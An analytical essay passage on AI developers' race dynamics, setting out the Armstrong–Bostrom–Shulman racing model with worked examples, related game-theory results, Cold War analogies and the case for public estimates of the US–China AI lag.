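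To apply the first condition, Anthropic has to know whether it is ahead. It held the record on Epoch AI's index in November, with 174 points, but the index compares only released models. If the best internal models score 2 to 15 points more than released ones, and Anthropic's best scores 182, OpenAI's could be six points behind or seven points ahead. Anthropic's leaders could honestly conclude that they don't know who is leading, and the policy would not require a delay. OpenAI would be equally unsure about Anthropic.

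Both policies also give a developer a reason to believe the more alarming reports about its rivals. Evidence that a rival's model is powerful and poorly protected would help OpenAI justify looser safeguards, and evidence of a close competitor would help Anthropic justify continued development. Neither company should be the only judge of this evidence. Outsiders can use published estimates from CAISI, AISI and Epoch AI to check at least the evidence about released models.

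### Whether better knowledge makes the race safer

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a short mathematical model of competing AI teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). They concluded that developers would take more risks if they knew more about each other.

In the model, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI avoids disaster equals the team's safety level, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% risk of disaster.

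A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. A safe victory by someone else is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers losing to be as bad as a disaster. With n teams, the safety level that the winner chooses depends on what the teams know:

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | μ / (n × e) |
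| Their own capability, c | c / (1 + (n − 1) × e) |
| Everyone's capability | Lead over the second team / e |

If two teams have a maximum capability of 2 and full enmity, and neither knows anything, both choose complete safety and each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to 55%, but only 90% of those victories would be safe, so its chance of a safe victory would fall to 49%.

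Suppose both teams' capabilities are public and one team leads by 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, the other team can win by choosing 0.39. The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above 0.5, the size of its lead, without risking a loss. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk of disaster is zero when teams know nothing about capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both are public.

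Learning about the rival's capability does not always raise the risk further. If the maximum capability and enmity are both 0.5, the same formulas give a risk of 50% when teams know nothing, 78% when each knows only its own capability, and 67% when each also knows its rival's. The risk is lower in the last case because a team that knows only its own modest capability cuts more corners than it needs to.

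The zero in the first example also depends on developers knowing less than any real developer does. OpenAI knows a good deal about its own models and can test Anthropic's. In practice, developers are choosing between a rough idea of a rival's capability and a better one.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that when capabilities are revealed, rivals who discover that they are close take more risks, while rivals who discover that they are far apart can take fewer. An economic model of patent races, published by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues in 1983, gives a reason for the drop in risk-taking. A company that can see it has fallen behind and has no way to leap ahead may give up, so the leader no longer has to hurry. If the companies learn of each other's progress late, the follower may hope to overtake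 unnoticed, and both keep racing.

None of these results covers a team that is confident and wrong. The formula for public capabilities can show what happens then. Suppose that enmity is 1 and the leader is really ahead by 0.6:

| Leader's belief about its lead | What follows | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (correct) | It chooses a safety of 0.6 and wins | 40% |
| 0.2 (too small) | It chooses 0.2 and wins | 80% |
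| 0.9 (too large) | It chooses 0.9, and the follower wins with just under 0.3 | Just over 70% |

Both mistakes lead to worse outcomes than an accurate estimate would. If the leading team overestimates the threat from its rivals, it becomes careless for no reason, and if it overestimates its lead, it lets a more careless team win.

Governments have continued weapons programmes after learning that they had overestimated a rival. In the late 1950s, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap". By September 1961, largely thanks to satellite photographs, the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Manhattan Project similarly began out of fear of a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944,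 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else kept working. In both cases, correcting the mistake removed the original reason to race, but by then there were other reasons to continue.

AI companies react quickly to news of a rival's progress. Google's management declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared one in December 2025 after Google released Gemini 3. Both threats were real, which fits the first effect that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe. The headline after Kimi K3's release that China had "erased" America's lead is closer to the missile gap. Reducing the two countries' positions to a single gap can also mislead, because they are not competing at exactly the same thing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues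 that Chinese developers are pursuing other lines of progress, partly because of the constraints on their industry.

Accurate public estimates of the lag between the United States and China therefore seem more likely to help than to harm, because politicians and journalists often misjudge it. The case for such estimates is weaker between American developers, who already know that they are close. Secret briefings for one side are the least promising, because their reported purpose is to help American companies stay ahead. If the CIA found that Moonshot was six months further behind than anyone thought, a developer could spend those months on safety tests or on a larger lead. Of the two policies, only Anthropic's gives it any reason to choose the tests.
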